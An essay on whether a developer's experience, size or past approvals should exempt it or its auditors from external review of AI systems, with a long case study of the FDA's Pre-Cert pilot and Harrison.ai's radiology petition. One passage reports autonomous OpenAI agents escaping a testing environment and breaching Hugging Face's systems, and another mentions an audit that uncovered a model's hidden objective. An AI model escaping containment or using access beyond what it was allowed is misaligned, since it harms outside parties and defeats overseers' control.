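# Whether experience, resources or credentials can justify exempting AI developers and auditors from external review

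## Competence proxies and the case for exempting those who hold them

In many industries, the law requires an outside party to check a product or company before the public relies on it. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, medical regulators clear diagnostic software, and accounting firms audit the annual reports of listed companies. Similar requirements are emerging for AI. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require AI audits or related assessments.

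Every external review scheme has to settle whom it covers, and a recurring proposal is to exempt organisations that look capable. The evidence is usually a competence proxy, an easily observed sign used in place of a direct measure of ability. Examples include years of experience, size, wealth, a credential or a past approval. In 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let radiology software makers that already held one clearance skip review of certain later products. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency refused because a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient".

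### Developers, deployers, auditors and the people who check them

Three kinds of organisation might ask to be exempt from external review. A developer builds an AI system. A deployer puts one to use, as a hospital does when it runs another company's software on its scans. An auditor is an outside person or firm that checks an organisation's claims, controls or compliance against a standard. (Someone who tests a model or system directly is an evaluator, though many writers use the two words loosely.) The roles overlap, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies that develop the most capable models often deploy them too, sometimes only inside the company. Auditors are included because they also offer experience and credentials as proof that they can do the job, and somebody has to decide whether to check their work.

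External review is an assessment by people who do not depend on the organisation under review and are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for AI evaluation. Independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computing power and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat tests, and belong to an institution that will last long enough to keep doing so.

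Some outside scrutiny is much more limited than this. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. How much the public loses from an exemption therefore depends on the kind of review that would otherwise take place.

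After a review produces findings, someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and the activity may proceed. Deciding that it is tolerable and may proceed is called risk acceptance. Government computer systems have a formal version of this. The glossary entry *security authorization to operate*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a senior official who authorises a system and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation.

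Older safety-critical industries set the tolerable level of risk in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to hurt anyone.

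Competence helps a company estimate a risk, but it does not entitle the company to accept that risk on other people's behalf.

### Three kinds of exemption

A competence exemption releases an organisation from external review on the presumption that it can do the job well. People often confuse it with two other exemptions granted for quite different reasons.

A burden exemption spares a small organisation because review would cost it too much, regardless of its ability. One example is a rule that excuses firms with fewer than fifty employees, which people can support without believing that small firms are safer. A low-risk exemption depends on the product, so a newcomer and a market leader get the same treatment for the same product. In 2026 the FDA proposed a list of Class II medical devices, the agency's middle tier of risk, that could go on sale without premarket review, subject to general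 limitations. AdvaMed (2026), the device industry's trade association, supported the list and argued that well-chosen exemptions let the agency and the industry concentrate on higher-risk technologies while other controls stay in place.

Confusing burden, low-risk and competence exemptions matters because each needs different evidence. A regulator can defend a burden exemption with figures on cost, and a low-risk exemption with the product type's record. To defend a competence exemption, it has to show that organisations with the chosen sign of competence fail less often than those without it. The confusion does the most harm when the criterion is size, because large size supports a competence exemption and small size supports a burden exemption, so a regime that granted both would review only mid-sized companies.

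Exemptions based on experience, resources or credentials give companies a reason to try to qualify for them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that firms may game thresholds and definitions to reduce their regulatory burden, and general-purpose AI makes this easier because it does not fit neatly into any one category of use.

### Reasons to exempt capable organisations

Insiders usually know their systems best. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) rates a company's own auditors as best placed to understand a complex new product and often to obtain the evidence. Some experiments support this. In one described by Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

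Their own study measured how much such access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make, and the auditor's size. Access was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. More data and more computing power helped more than access did in estimating how unequally a model treats two groups. The audits were simulated and the models audited were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a team of people examining a frontier system. They do suggest that an insider's advantage is large for some questions and modest for others, and that giving outsiders the same access could be an alternative to exempting insiders.

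External review is also expensive. Stein and colleagues asked eleven specialists what it takes to audit one advanced model. Checking a company's quality-management documents takes one to three people between two and eight weeks. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, was estimated to take 10 to 100 people a month, assuming the risks turn out to be severe. The figures are rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, but the range alone explains why companies object. The expense also recurs, because AI systems change so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Delaying a useful product also harms the people it would have helped, and a developer with ten good products has a fair complaint if its eleventh waits as long as a new developer's first.

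Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Stein and colleagues estimate that US regulators employ about 1,800 people for auditing work in aviation and about 1,200 in medical devices, and that a comparable public body for AI might need hundreds. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of technical experts, many of whom own shares in the companies they would audit. With so few reviewers, reviewing careful companies leaves less time for reviewing careless ones.

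This last argument is the best of the group because it can succeed even if the proxy is weak. If reviewers cannot get to everyone, some rule has to decide who goes without review, and a slightly informative proxy is better than choosing at random. But the argument only supports reviewing holders of the proxy later, less often, or by random sample. It does not justify exempting them, since they could still be reviewed under any of these arrangements.

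### Reasons to review them anyway

A competence proxy describes an organisation rather than the product that causes the harm. The aviation figure of one in a billion applies to particular failures of an aircraft, and the manufacturer's age or balance sheet cannot establish it. A past approval is more relevant because someone examined a system, but it was an earlier one. Brundage and colleagues propose that even a proper audit should lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding, for instance when the developer changes the model or its safety settings. A standing exemption for past success would remain in force after such changes.

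Defenders can fairly answer that organisations matter too. Brundage and colleagues themselves want auditors to examine whole companies, because they think risk arises from the way software, hardware and governance interact. But they mean inspecting how a company makes decisions, with access to records and staff, and counting its years in business is a poor substitute for that.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why internal checks fall short. Developers cannot foresee all the external risks of what they build, and competition on capability, speed and market position puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Experience may help developers foresee risks, but it does not obviously reduce the competitive pressure, and a skilled developer who wished to mislead a regulator would presumably do it better than a less skilled one.

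Inside knowledge protects the public only if someone inside has the job of using it to challenge the company's plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of leading AI companies and found internal audit almost entirely absent from them.

The remaining objection is that the people an AI system injures did not consent to rely on the developer's judgement. They may be patients, bystanders or the users of some other company's network. The NIST glossary shows how easily their consent is overlooked. One version of its definition gives the decision to a senior federal official, while another gives it to "a senior organizational official", who accepts risk to the same individuals, other organisations and nation. A public official who accepts risk for others at least answers to them through the law, whereas a company executive mostly answers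 to shareholders. The objection holds even if the proxy is excellent, because a very able company still chooses how much danger to impose on others.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A proxy's usefulness depends on its predictive validity, which is how strongly it correlates with the later performance it is meant to predict. The figures that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 80 are adequate and 20 are inadequate. Some proxy for competence, such as ten years in the business, is held by 70% of the adequate developers and 40% of the inadequate ones. That makes 56 adequate holders and 8 inadequate ones, so 12.5% of holders are inadequate, compared with 20% of all developers. The correlation between holding the proxy and being adequate is 0.25.

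Suppose a share *q* of the developers in a group are inadequate, and an inadequate developer's product always causes a harm *H* unless review catches it. If each review costs *c* and catches half of these failures, reviewing one developer from the group prevents an expected harm of *q* × ½ × *H*. Skipping the review is worthwhile only if that is less than *c*, meaning *H* is below 2*c*/*q*.

| Group | Developers | Inadequate | Share inadequate | Skipping review pays if harm is below |
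|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ignoring the proxy | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 × cost of review |
| Holders | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 16 × cost |
| Non-holders | 36 | 12 | 33.3% | 6 × cost |
| Holders, once 70% of inadequate developers have the proxy | 70 | 14 | 20% | 10 × cost |

The proxy is therefore useful when the harm is between 6 and 16 times the cost of review, because the regulator should then review only the non-holders. Below that range nobody is worth reviewing, and above it everybody is. The proxy also helps when staff are scarce, since a regulator that can carry out only 36 reviews would reach about 7 inadequate developers by picking at random and 12 by picking non-holders.

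The proxy still has only a modest effect. It moves the break-even point for holders from 10 to 16, a factor of 1.6. If only one inadequate product in a hundred did any harm, the thresholds would be 1,000 and 1,600, and the factor would be the same. The possible harms from AI products differ by far more than that, for example between a tool that sorts photographs and one that reads mammograms, so a regulator who wants to save effort will usually learn more from asking what harm the product could do than from asking who made it.

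The table's last row shows what happens if inadequate developers acquire the proxy as often as adequate ones. They have a motive to do so once it earns an exemption, and they can get many proxies by hiring people with the credential, buying a firm that has the approval, or simply waiting. If 70% of both groups hold the proxy, 14 of the 70 holders are inadequate. That is 20%, the same as among all developers, so the correlation has fallen to zero. Using the old threshold now produces a net loss. If the harm is 15 times the cost of a review, each skipped review saves 1 and allows 1.5 in expected harm that the review would have prevented. The regulator can't see the change, because the holders look the same as before.

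The developer usually saves the cost of a skipped review while others bear most of the harm, but the example so far has assumed that one party bears both. If the harm is 40 times the cost of review, reviewing a holder prevents 2.5 units of expected harm for each unit spent, so society should want the review done. A developer who would pay for only a tenth of the harm gains 0.25 units for each unit spent and prefers to skip the review. Its break-even ratio of harm to cost rises from 16 to 160, and a developer who bears none of the harm has no break-even point. Both adequate and inadequate developers will therefore ask for the exemption, so the request can't be used to tell them apart. Legal liability narrows the gap between the developer's interests and society's to the extent that victims can collect.

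The same reasoning can favour the applicant. If review keeps a useful product from patients for a year, their loss belongs in *c*, and a larger *c* raises every threshold in the table. But the example assumes that developers behave the same way whether or not they are reviewed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies which expect independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, and exempting a company would remove that pressure.

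### Who audits in nine high-risk industries

Existing audit regimes offer some evidence of how governments have handled this question. Stein and colleagues compared eight regimes in the United States and one in the European Union, which covers large online platforms. They scored the conditions in each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They group four of these conditions under "criticality": the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor needs. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the auditors' skills, and public attention. Separately, they ranked the regimes by how far a public body itself develops the audit and collects and judges the evidence.

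| Regime | Average score | Rank by public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1 |
| Aircraft certification | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 6 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 |
| Ratings of securities | 1.50 | 9 |

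The two orderings agree almost perfectly. Public bodies tend to do the auditing themselves where failure could be severe and claims are hard to verify, and they leave more of it to private firms elsewhere. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86 by the same method, a range that extends from below the power grids' score to above the nuclear plants'.

The pattern deserves limited weight because it rests on only nine cases and some of the scores are crude. The method measures uncertainty partly by the length of the relevant technical standards. It rates the potential harm to outsiders from securities ratings as low, based on a risk-register entry about a technical failure at a retail bank, which is hard to reconcile with rating agencies' role in the 2008 financial crisis. Power grids also fit the pattern poorly, since the register classes a grid failure as catastrophic but the regulator's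 only role in the audits is to develop the standards. More fundamentally, Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes works, and they do not claim to have shown that criticality causes public involvement. Governments may have put public auditors in the right places, or merely where press attention was greatest.

None of the conditions in the comparison is the audited company's experience, wealth or record, and the hazard and the market distinguish the regimes well without them. This is weak evidence against competence exemptions, since the study did not look for companies that earn lighter treatment within an industry. It did find that regimes loosen with time. In aviation, nuclear power and health care, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and then let private auditors take over some of the work. Stein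 and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure. A company's long record meets neither condition by itself, though the years of inspection behind it may be how the regulator comes to understand the risks and standardise the test.

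## Medical software: precertified companies and the 2025 radiology petition

The FDA has twice considered letting a software company's record replace part of the review of its products. It explored the idea from 2017 to 2022 in a pilot programme called Pre-Cert. In 2025 Harrison.ai asked for a simpler version, which the agency refused in April 2026. Pre-Cert assessed competence carefully, through a long examination of the participating companies, whereas Harrison.ai proposed a crude measure that relied mainly on one past approval.

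Many moderate-risk devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and it cannot sell the device until the FDA agrees.

### How the Pre-Cert pilot worked

The law behind this system dates from 1976, and the FDA thought it a poor fit for software, which companies keep changing after release. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency's final report, describes its alternative and what became of it. The FDA would first judge whether a company had a culture of quality and could build safe software. Companies that passed would get a streamlined review of each new product and would keep sending the agency data on how their products performed in use. The FDA also wanted to know whether some low-risk products could skip individual review.

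Nine companies took part. FDA staff assessed them through "excellence appraisals", some in person and some remote, in which they met employees including software and security engineers, clinical specialists, customer service teams and human resources staff. The appraisals covered twelve areas, including leadership, staffing, risk management, testing and the supervision of outside suppliers. The least mature companies could show that their staff followed the company's written procedures. More mature companies could show that they used measurements of their own processes to support safety, and the most mature could point to specific cases where a measurement had led them to improve a device.

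The FDA also compiled 250 performance indicators and metrics from the appraisals, site visits, a public workshop, comments and published research. It sorted the common indicators into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checking that an update has not broken something that used to work), releases, rollbacks of faulty updates, services, and security. The excellence appraisal is much more informative than a competence proxy such as age or size because it tried to measure a company's ability directly.

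The FDA planned two kinds of test to find out whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. In the retrospective test, staff returned to submissions the agency had already reviewed and used a summary of an appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. Only two formats seemed workable: a bare statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without looking further, and a detailed report, which they would study with the particular device in mind. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal firsthand. Presumably they could tell from a short summary that a colleague was satisfied, but not whether the colleague's reasons applied to the product under review.

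The prospective test used real applications that volunteers submitted through the De Novo pathway, which is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. FDA staff reviewed each application in the normal way and compared the result with a "mock" package, which combined an appraisal with a streamlined review and did not influence the actual decision. This is a good design because it puts the same product through both methods. Unfortunately, the FDA decided during the test that De Novo applications were not best suited to it, and the final report contains no count of how often the two methods agreed.

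### Why appraisals could not replace product reviews

The FDA concluded that organisational appraisals could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This wording leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some of them, but the agency did not name any. It said it needed more work even to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It considered device-specific reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices.

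Some facts about a device "cannot be gleaned through an organizational appraisal", as the FDA put it. A company may test its code thoroughly, fix defects quickly and train its staff well, and still build a program that misses strokes in a group of patients whose scans were rare in its training data. An appraiser could check whether the company looks for that sort of problem, but finding out whether the program has it requires clinical data on that program.

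If several years of access to companies' staff and internal data did not let the FDA identify products it could safely leave unreviewed, then cruder signs, such as a company's age, wealth or past approvals, are unlikely to do so.

The pilot was also a weak experiment, mostly for legal reasons. A federal paperwork law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more parties, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. It formally used the new approach only for De Novo applications, which left it with few devices to study. Each De Novo decision would also have set rules for every later equivalent device, including those from companies outside the pilot, so the FDA could not confine the experiment to its participants. It also could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. They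 volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

One problem arose because the FDA chose not to set criteria or indicators before the first appraisals. It wanted to learn which ones mattered, but the resulting appraisals were not specific enough for a regulator to base decisions on. The FDA said a permanent scheme would have to define in advance what it was looking for and train dedicated teams to apply the definitions consistently.

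More importantly for competence exemptions, the pilot never tested whether a good appraisal predicts safer products. The FDA started from the premise that rigorous development processes produce safe software, and it did not follow products into use to see whether companies with better appraisals had fewer failures. Nine companies could hardly have settled the question anyway. With so few, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and a useful proxy could easily have a correlation well below that. The participants had also joined a programme meant for excellent companies, so they probably differed from one another less than companies across the industry do, which would make a correlation harder to detect. It is therefore still quite possible that a good appraisal predicts safer products on average. The FDA's conclusion was about whether an appraisal can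 replace evidence on a particular product.

The FDA still saw promise in the approach. Much of what a company submits with each product describes how it writes and tests software in general, and the agency thought it could consider that information once for several products. It also learned more from indicators of how well a company's processes worked over time than from reading the procedures. A future scheme might appraise companies that make devices at every level of risk, drop some product reviews, and focus the rest on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters specific to the device. This would need new legislation. Product reviews would still cover the questions an appraisal can't answer, so a good company would benefit mostly from shorter reviews.

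Even that benefit would go mainly to established companies. Al-Faruque (2022) notes in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that new entrants would struggle to supply the data needed for a good appraisal. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority for Pre-Cert, raised the same concern in an interview with Al-Faruque, although his clients are mostly established firms. A start-up with no history would get the slower review, and patients would wait longer for its product than for an equally good one from a large competitor.

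### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading medical scans, filed its petition in October 2025. Its proposal did not include an appraisal. A manufacturer with one earlier qualifying clearance could have marketed further products without a new 510(k), although it could still have chosen to file one. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists four types of radiology software and the clearances that would have qualified a manufacturer for each.

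| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on a scan that may be abnormal | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a suspicious finding that the user has identified | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Does both | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Triage and notification | Flags scans that a radiologist should read sooner | Triage and notification |

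In exchange, manufacturers would have taken on duties after the product went on sale, which the American College of Radiology (2026) described in a comment to the FDA. A manufacturer would have had to write and carry out a plan that included performance monitoring, let users export the AI's results, and put the instructions in the software. It could have supplied the product only to sites that ran a training programme for it. The existing quality-system rules and the technical requirements for each type of device would have stayed in force. The manufacturer would still have had to test its product, but the FDA would not have examined the tests before the product was used on patients' scans.

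Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients were missing out. In *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Carey reports the company's claim that manufacturers often cut down their products for the US market and seek clearance only for a few narrow tasks. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the refusal, Harrison.ai contrasts this with software used abroad that can check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. It says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033. These figures come from an interested party, but the harm they describe is real, since someone's lung cancer may go unnoticed if a rural hospital lacks a working tool at night.

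Another manufacturer, Lunit, made the competence argument more directly. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, Lunit told the FDA that repeated 510(k) submissions from experienced companies bring diminishing returns for safety, and that the proposal would still keep out "unproven manufacturers".

One clearance is weak evidence of experience, though. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a study of the FDA's public list, counts 740 companies with authorised AI devices. Of these, 502 had exactly one device, while 13 had 247 between them, an average of 19 each. The list covers every medical specialty, so it only roughly describes the companies Harrison.ai had in mind. But the petition's rule would have excluded only complete newcomers, giving a radiology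 company with one suitable clearance the same freedom as a company with 19.

The petition also sat awkwardly with the law it relied on. Congress allows the FDA to exempt a moderate-risk device from 510(k) review if the review is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The Federal Register notice gives the four factors that the agency generally considers:

- The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks inherent in it.
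- The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
- Users will readily detect any change that could affect safety or effectiveness before it does harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk.
- Changes to the device are unlikely to move it into a different regulatory class.

None of these factors concerns the manufacturer. They are grounds for exempting low-risk devices, but Harrison.ai was using the procedure to seek an exemption based on the manufacturer's competence. If the software met all four factors, it would be hard to see why newcomers should still need a review. Otherwise, Harrison.ai needed good evidence that a prior clearance compensated for the factors the software did not meet.

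In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, officials had proposed permanently exempting some devices and software from FDA review without any such condition, drawing on temporary measures from the COVID-19 pandemic. The next administration withdrew the proposal as "published without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

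Harrison.ai had reason to hope for a better reception. If the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days, the law treats it as granted, as Aguilar reported in *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* (2026). The agency's leaders had promised deregulation, and the new director of its Digital Health Center of Excellence, Rick Abramson, was a former senior executive of a Harrison.ai subsidiary. Exempting any kind of product because an agency did not respond is risky, since the lack of response could result from a backlog as easily as from a judgement.

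### What radiologists told the FDA

The American College of Radiology asked its members for their views on the petition and, without opposing it outright, listed changes that the FDA should make if it granted an exemption. Members doubted that one clearance showed a mature quality system across all kinds of detection and diagnosis software. The college also warned that companies might make "strategic" submissions, getting a simple product cleared in order to release more complex ones without review.

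The college proposed making the required experience more specific. The earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of device, with technology of equivalent risk, in a clinically relevant area. Under its proposal, experience with software for chest CT scans could count towards software for abdominal CT scans, but experience with flat chest X-rays would not count towards three-dimensional chest CT. A clearance for a narrow image-recognition network would also not cover a product built on a general-purpose model. The college also suggested that FDA staff audit a manufacturer's readiness before its first exemption.

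These conditions would make the proxy more accurate. But the closer the earlier product must be to the new one, the fewer products would qualify for the exemption, and the more work the FDA would have to do to decide which ones do. Adding an audit would also make the scheme more like Pre-Cert.

The college's members also worried about who would do the checking instead. Large hospitals might be able to test new software themselves, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances, and nobody pays radiologists separately for this work. The public would also lose information, because the summaries the FDA publishes with each 510(k) are the main public source of information on how these products perform. The college proposed replacing them with other public summaries and making participation in an independent national registry compulsory. It offered its own registry as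 an example, so it had an interest in that recommendation.

The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), opposed the exemption. It argued that relying on a developer's track record "risks conflating engineering capability with clinical validity". A model's accuracy depends on the patients, scanners, diseases and working practices where it is used, so a model that did well in one hospital can do much worse in another, even on the same task. When it misses a tumour, the radiologist gets no warning and sees no sign that the software has failed. RSNA added that monitoring after sale was too undeveloped to replace review before sale.

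Opinions on the petition did not always match commercial interests. Radiology Business reports that RevealDx, which had just obtained a clearance, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, and a patients' group also strongly opposed it.

### The FDA's reasons for refusing

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. According to Carey, its first objection was that a finding of substantial equivalence only compares a device with an older one. It does not certify that the company's methods would suit a different product, that its staff would apply those methods well, or that they would use the same methods again. The FDA added that the holder of a clearance may have no experience with the processes behind the cleared device, as can presumably happen when a company buys a finished product or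 pays a contractor to develop it. The agency said that Harrison.ai had provided no evidence to address these points.

The FDA also thought that relevant skills often fail to transfer. A developer has to understand how clinicians work in the relevant area, assemble a suitable and representative set of scans, and decide what counts as the correct answer for each one. All of these can change with the disease. They also change with the task, because testing whether software finds lesions requires different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion that a radiologist has already found. Harrison.ai's rule would have let a clearance for the first task cover the second.

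To try to meet the third of the FDA's exemption factors, Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software, either by looking at the scans themselves or through routine testing. The agency replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist reads the scan. In breast screening, for example, if the software marks a suspicious area, the doctor often cannot tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. Radiologists will catch some errors, particularly obvious ones. But they use this software because they expect it to detect things they would miss, and those are the cases in which they are least able to check it.

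Aguilar reported in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (2026) that the FDA also objected to letting each manufacturer determine what action was needed to mitigate its device's risks. Harrison.ai's proposal gave the agency no way to evaluate the individual plans. It would therefore have left manufacturers both to assess the risks and to decide whether to accept them.

Harrison.ai had also pointed to the small number of reported injuries and malfunctions. The FDA answered that adverse event reports do not include performance failures such as false positives, and that its own reviews might partly explain the low numbers. The first point is convincing. The American College of Radiology similarly observed that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just records a different conclusion and takes no further action.

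The second answer is reasonable, but it is awkward as a general principle. If a good record under review never counts because review may have caused it, no record could ever justify less review. A fairer test would look at places where the same products face lighter checks. Harrison.ai has some evidence of this kind. It says in a November 2026 press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, that it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents or safety corrections reported. This would be impressive if someone had compared a sample of those readings with the patients' eventual diagnoses, but a count of reports has the weakness that the FDA and the college described.

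The same press release compares Harrison.ai with other companies. The FDA gives "breakthrough" status to some promising devices, and Harrison.ai had obtained clearance for two of its four, whereas only 16% of all such devices have received marketing authorisation. With only four devices, a company whose devices each had the average 16% chance would still get at least two through about 12% of the time. The FDA has not yet cleared the latest of Harrison.ai's four, which is software that drafts whole radiology reports.

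### Every submission on hold

According to Carey, the FDA said in its letter that it had looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one on hold before clearing it, pausing the review while the manufacturer answered the agency's questions. In each case, the reasons included deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorisation for similar software.

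Harrison.ai cites the same statistic in slightly different words. It refers to all submissions filed and says that testing was the problem in most cases, while Carey refers only to cleared submissions and says that testing was the problem in every case. If the figure covers only cleared products, then all of them eventually satisfied the FDA, and the figure leaves out any that the agency rejected or the manufacturer withdrew. Carey's version is probably safer to use because it is more detailed and does not come from the losing side. Neither account gives the number of submissions, or the rate of holds for other kinds of device, which would show whether this rate is unusual.

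The statistic weakens the claim that experienced companies can skip review because they already know how to do it. Every manufacturer in the group had prior authorisation and still received a hold. If these products had been exempt, they could have gone on sale with whatever deficiencies the reviewers found.

But it can't show whether experienced manufacturers did better than new ones, because a hold doesn't measure how many deficiencies a submission has or how serious they are. As an invented example, suppose reviewers check 30 separate points and put a submission on hold if any one of them is deficient. A new manufacturer gets each point wrong 20% of the time and an experienced one 10% of the time. The new manufacturer will face a hold in 99.9% of cases and the experienced one in 96%. If experienced manufacturers sent in a dozen submissions, there would be about a 60% chance that all twelve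 were put on hold, even though these manufacturers make half as many mistakes. To detect the difference, the FDA would have to compare the number and seriousness of the deficiencies in each group, and the published accounts don't include that comparison.

Harrison.ai and the FDA draw opposite lessons from the problems with submissions. The company suggests that if every submission runs into trouble, including those from companies that have succeeded before, the agency may be asking for the wrong evidence. It particularly objects to having many radiologists read the same set of cases, which is slow and expensive, and would prefer to rely mainly on tests of the software alone. The American College of Radiology has some sympathy with this view. It suggested that studies of whether software improves readers' performance may matter less if only people qualified to interpret scans independently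 can use the product.

Harrison.ai may be right about the evidence, since the statistic combines deficiencies in method with deficiencies in results. A deficiency in method might mean only that the manufacturer ran a sensible study that the FDA did not accept, while a deficiency in results could mean that the product didn't work well enough. But if the requirements are too strict, they are too strict for first-time manufacturers as well. That would be a reason to change them for everyone, not to excuse only the manufacturers that have met them once.

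It would help to know what manufacturers did between the hold and the clearance. If they typically just supplied more paperwork, review added delay but little safety. If they retrained the software, changed its settings or dropped claims it could not support, review protected patients. Harrison.ai itself recommends that the FDA track how often manufacturers remove findings or narrow a product's uses after feedback from the agency. The company expects this record to reveal useful tools that Americans are missing. If the FDA separated first-time from repeat manufacturers, it would also show how far experience reduces the need for corrections.

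### Approving changes in advance

The FDA told Harrison.ai that it could achieve some of its aims through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates to its software in advance. Once the FDA has agreed to the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission for each one. Thompson, the lawyer who criticised Pre-Cert, had favoured an early version of this idea, in which the manufacturer sets out how its algorithm may change and how it will test each change to make sure the product remains safe and effective. He told Al-Faruque in 2022 that the FDA could do much of this under existing law and had already approved several products on that basis.

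Like a competence exemption, this removes repeated reviews, but it does so because the FDA has already seen what the manufacturer intends to do and how it will check the result. The FDA can accept a first-time manufacturer with a good plan and turn down an experienced one whose plan is vague. A company that later wants to do something outside the plan needs a new review, whatever its record.

The method still depends on the manufacturer to run the agreed tests honestly and to notice when an update goes wrong. RSNA doubts that this is enough in a radiology department, where products from several companies may interact in ways that no single vendor can see. The plans are currently voluntary, and RSNA considers their use inconsistent. It wants the FDA to make them compulsory and to let radiologists and hospitals report problems directly to the agency as well as to the vendors.

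These plans solve only part of Harrison.ai's problem. They help a company improve a product that the FDA has already cleared. Harrison.ai's main complaint was the standard of evidence for a comprehensive new product, which the plans do not lower. Someone who believes the US standard is too high will therefore find them disappointing, but that disagreement is about what evidence a product needs and has little to do with the maker's competence.

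Some proposals would still treat organisations differently according to their type. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when it launched Pre-Cert, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Whether this amounted to a competence exemption would depend on how much external review the framework kept.

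Generative AI makes it harder to specify changes in advance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these products accept open-ended questions, can answer similar ones differently, and often run on another company's model, which may itself change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate them, without committing to any approach. The FDA's announcement (2026) describes a "competency assessment" of the device, inspired by how doctors train and qualify. The device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, and the manufacturer would then have to confirm its performance with clinical evidence.

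*FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with repeated benchmark tests and clinicians checking samples of the product's output. Harrison.ai had proposed a similar trade, but the manufacturer's earlier clearance would have replaced any FDA review of the new product before sale.

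## Aviation: certification work delegated to Boeing

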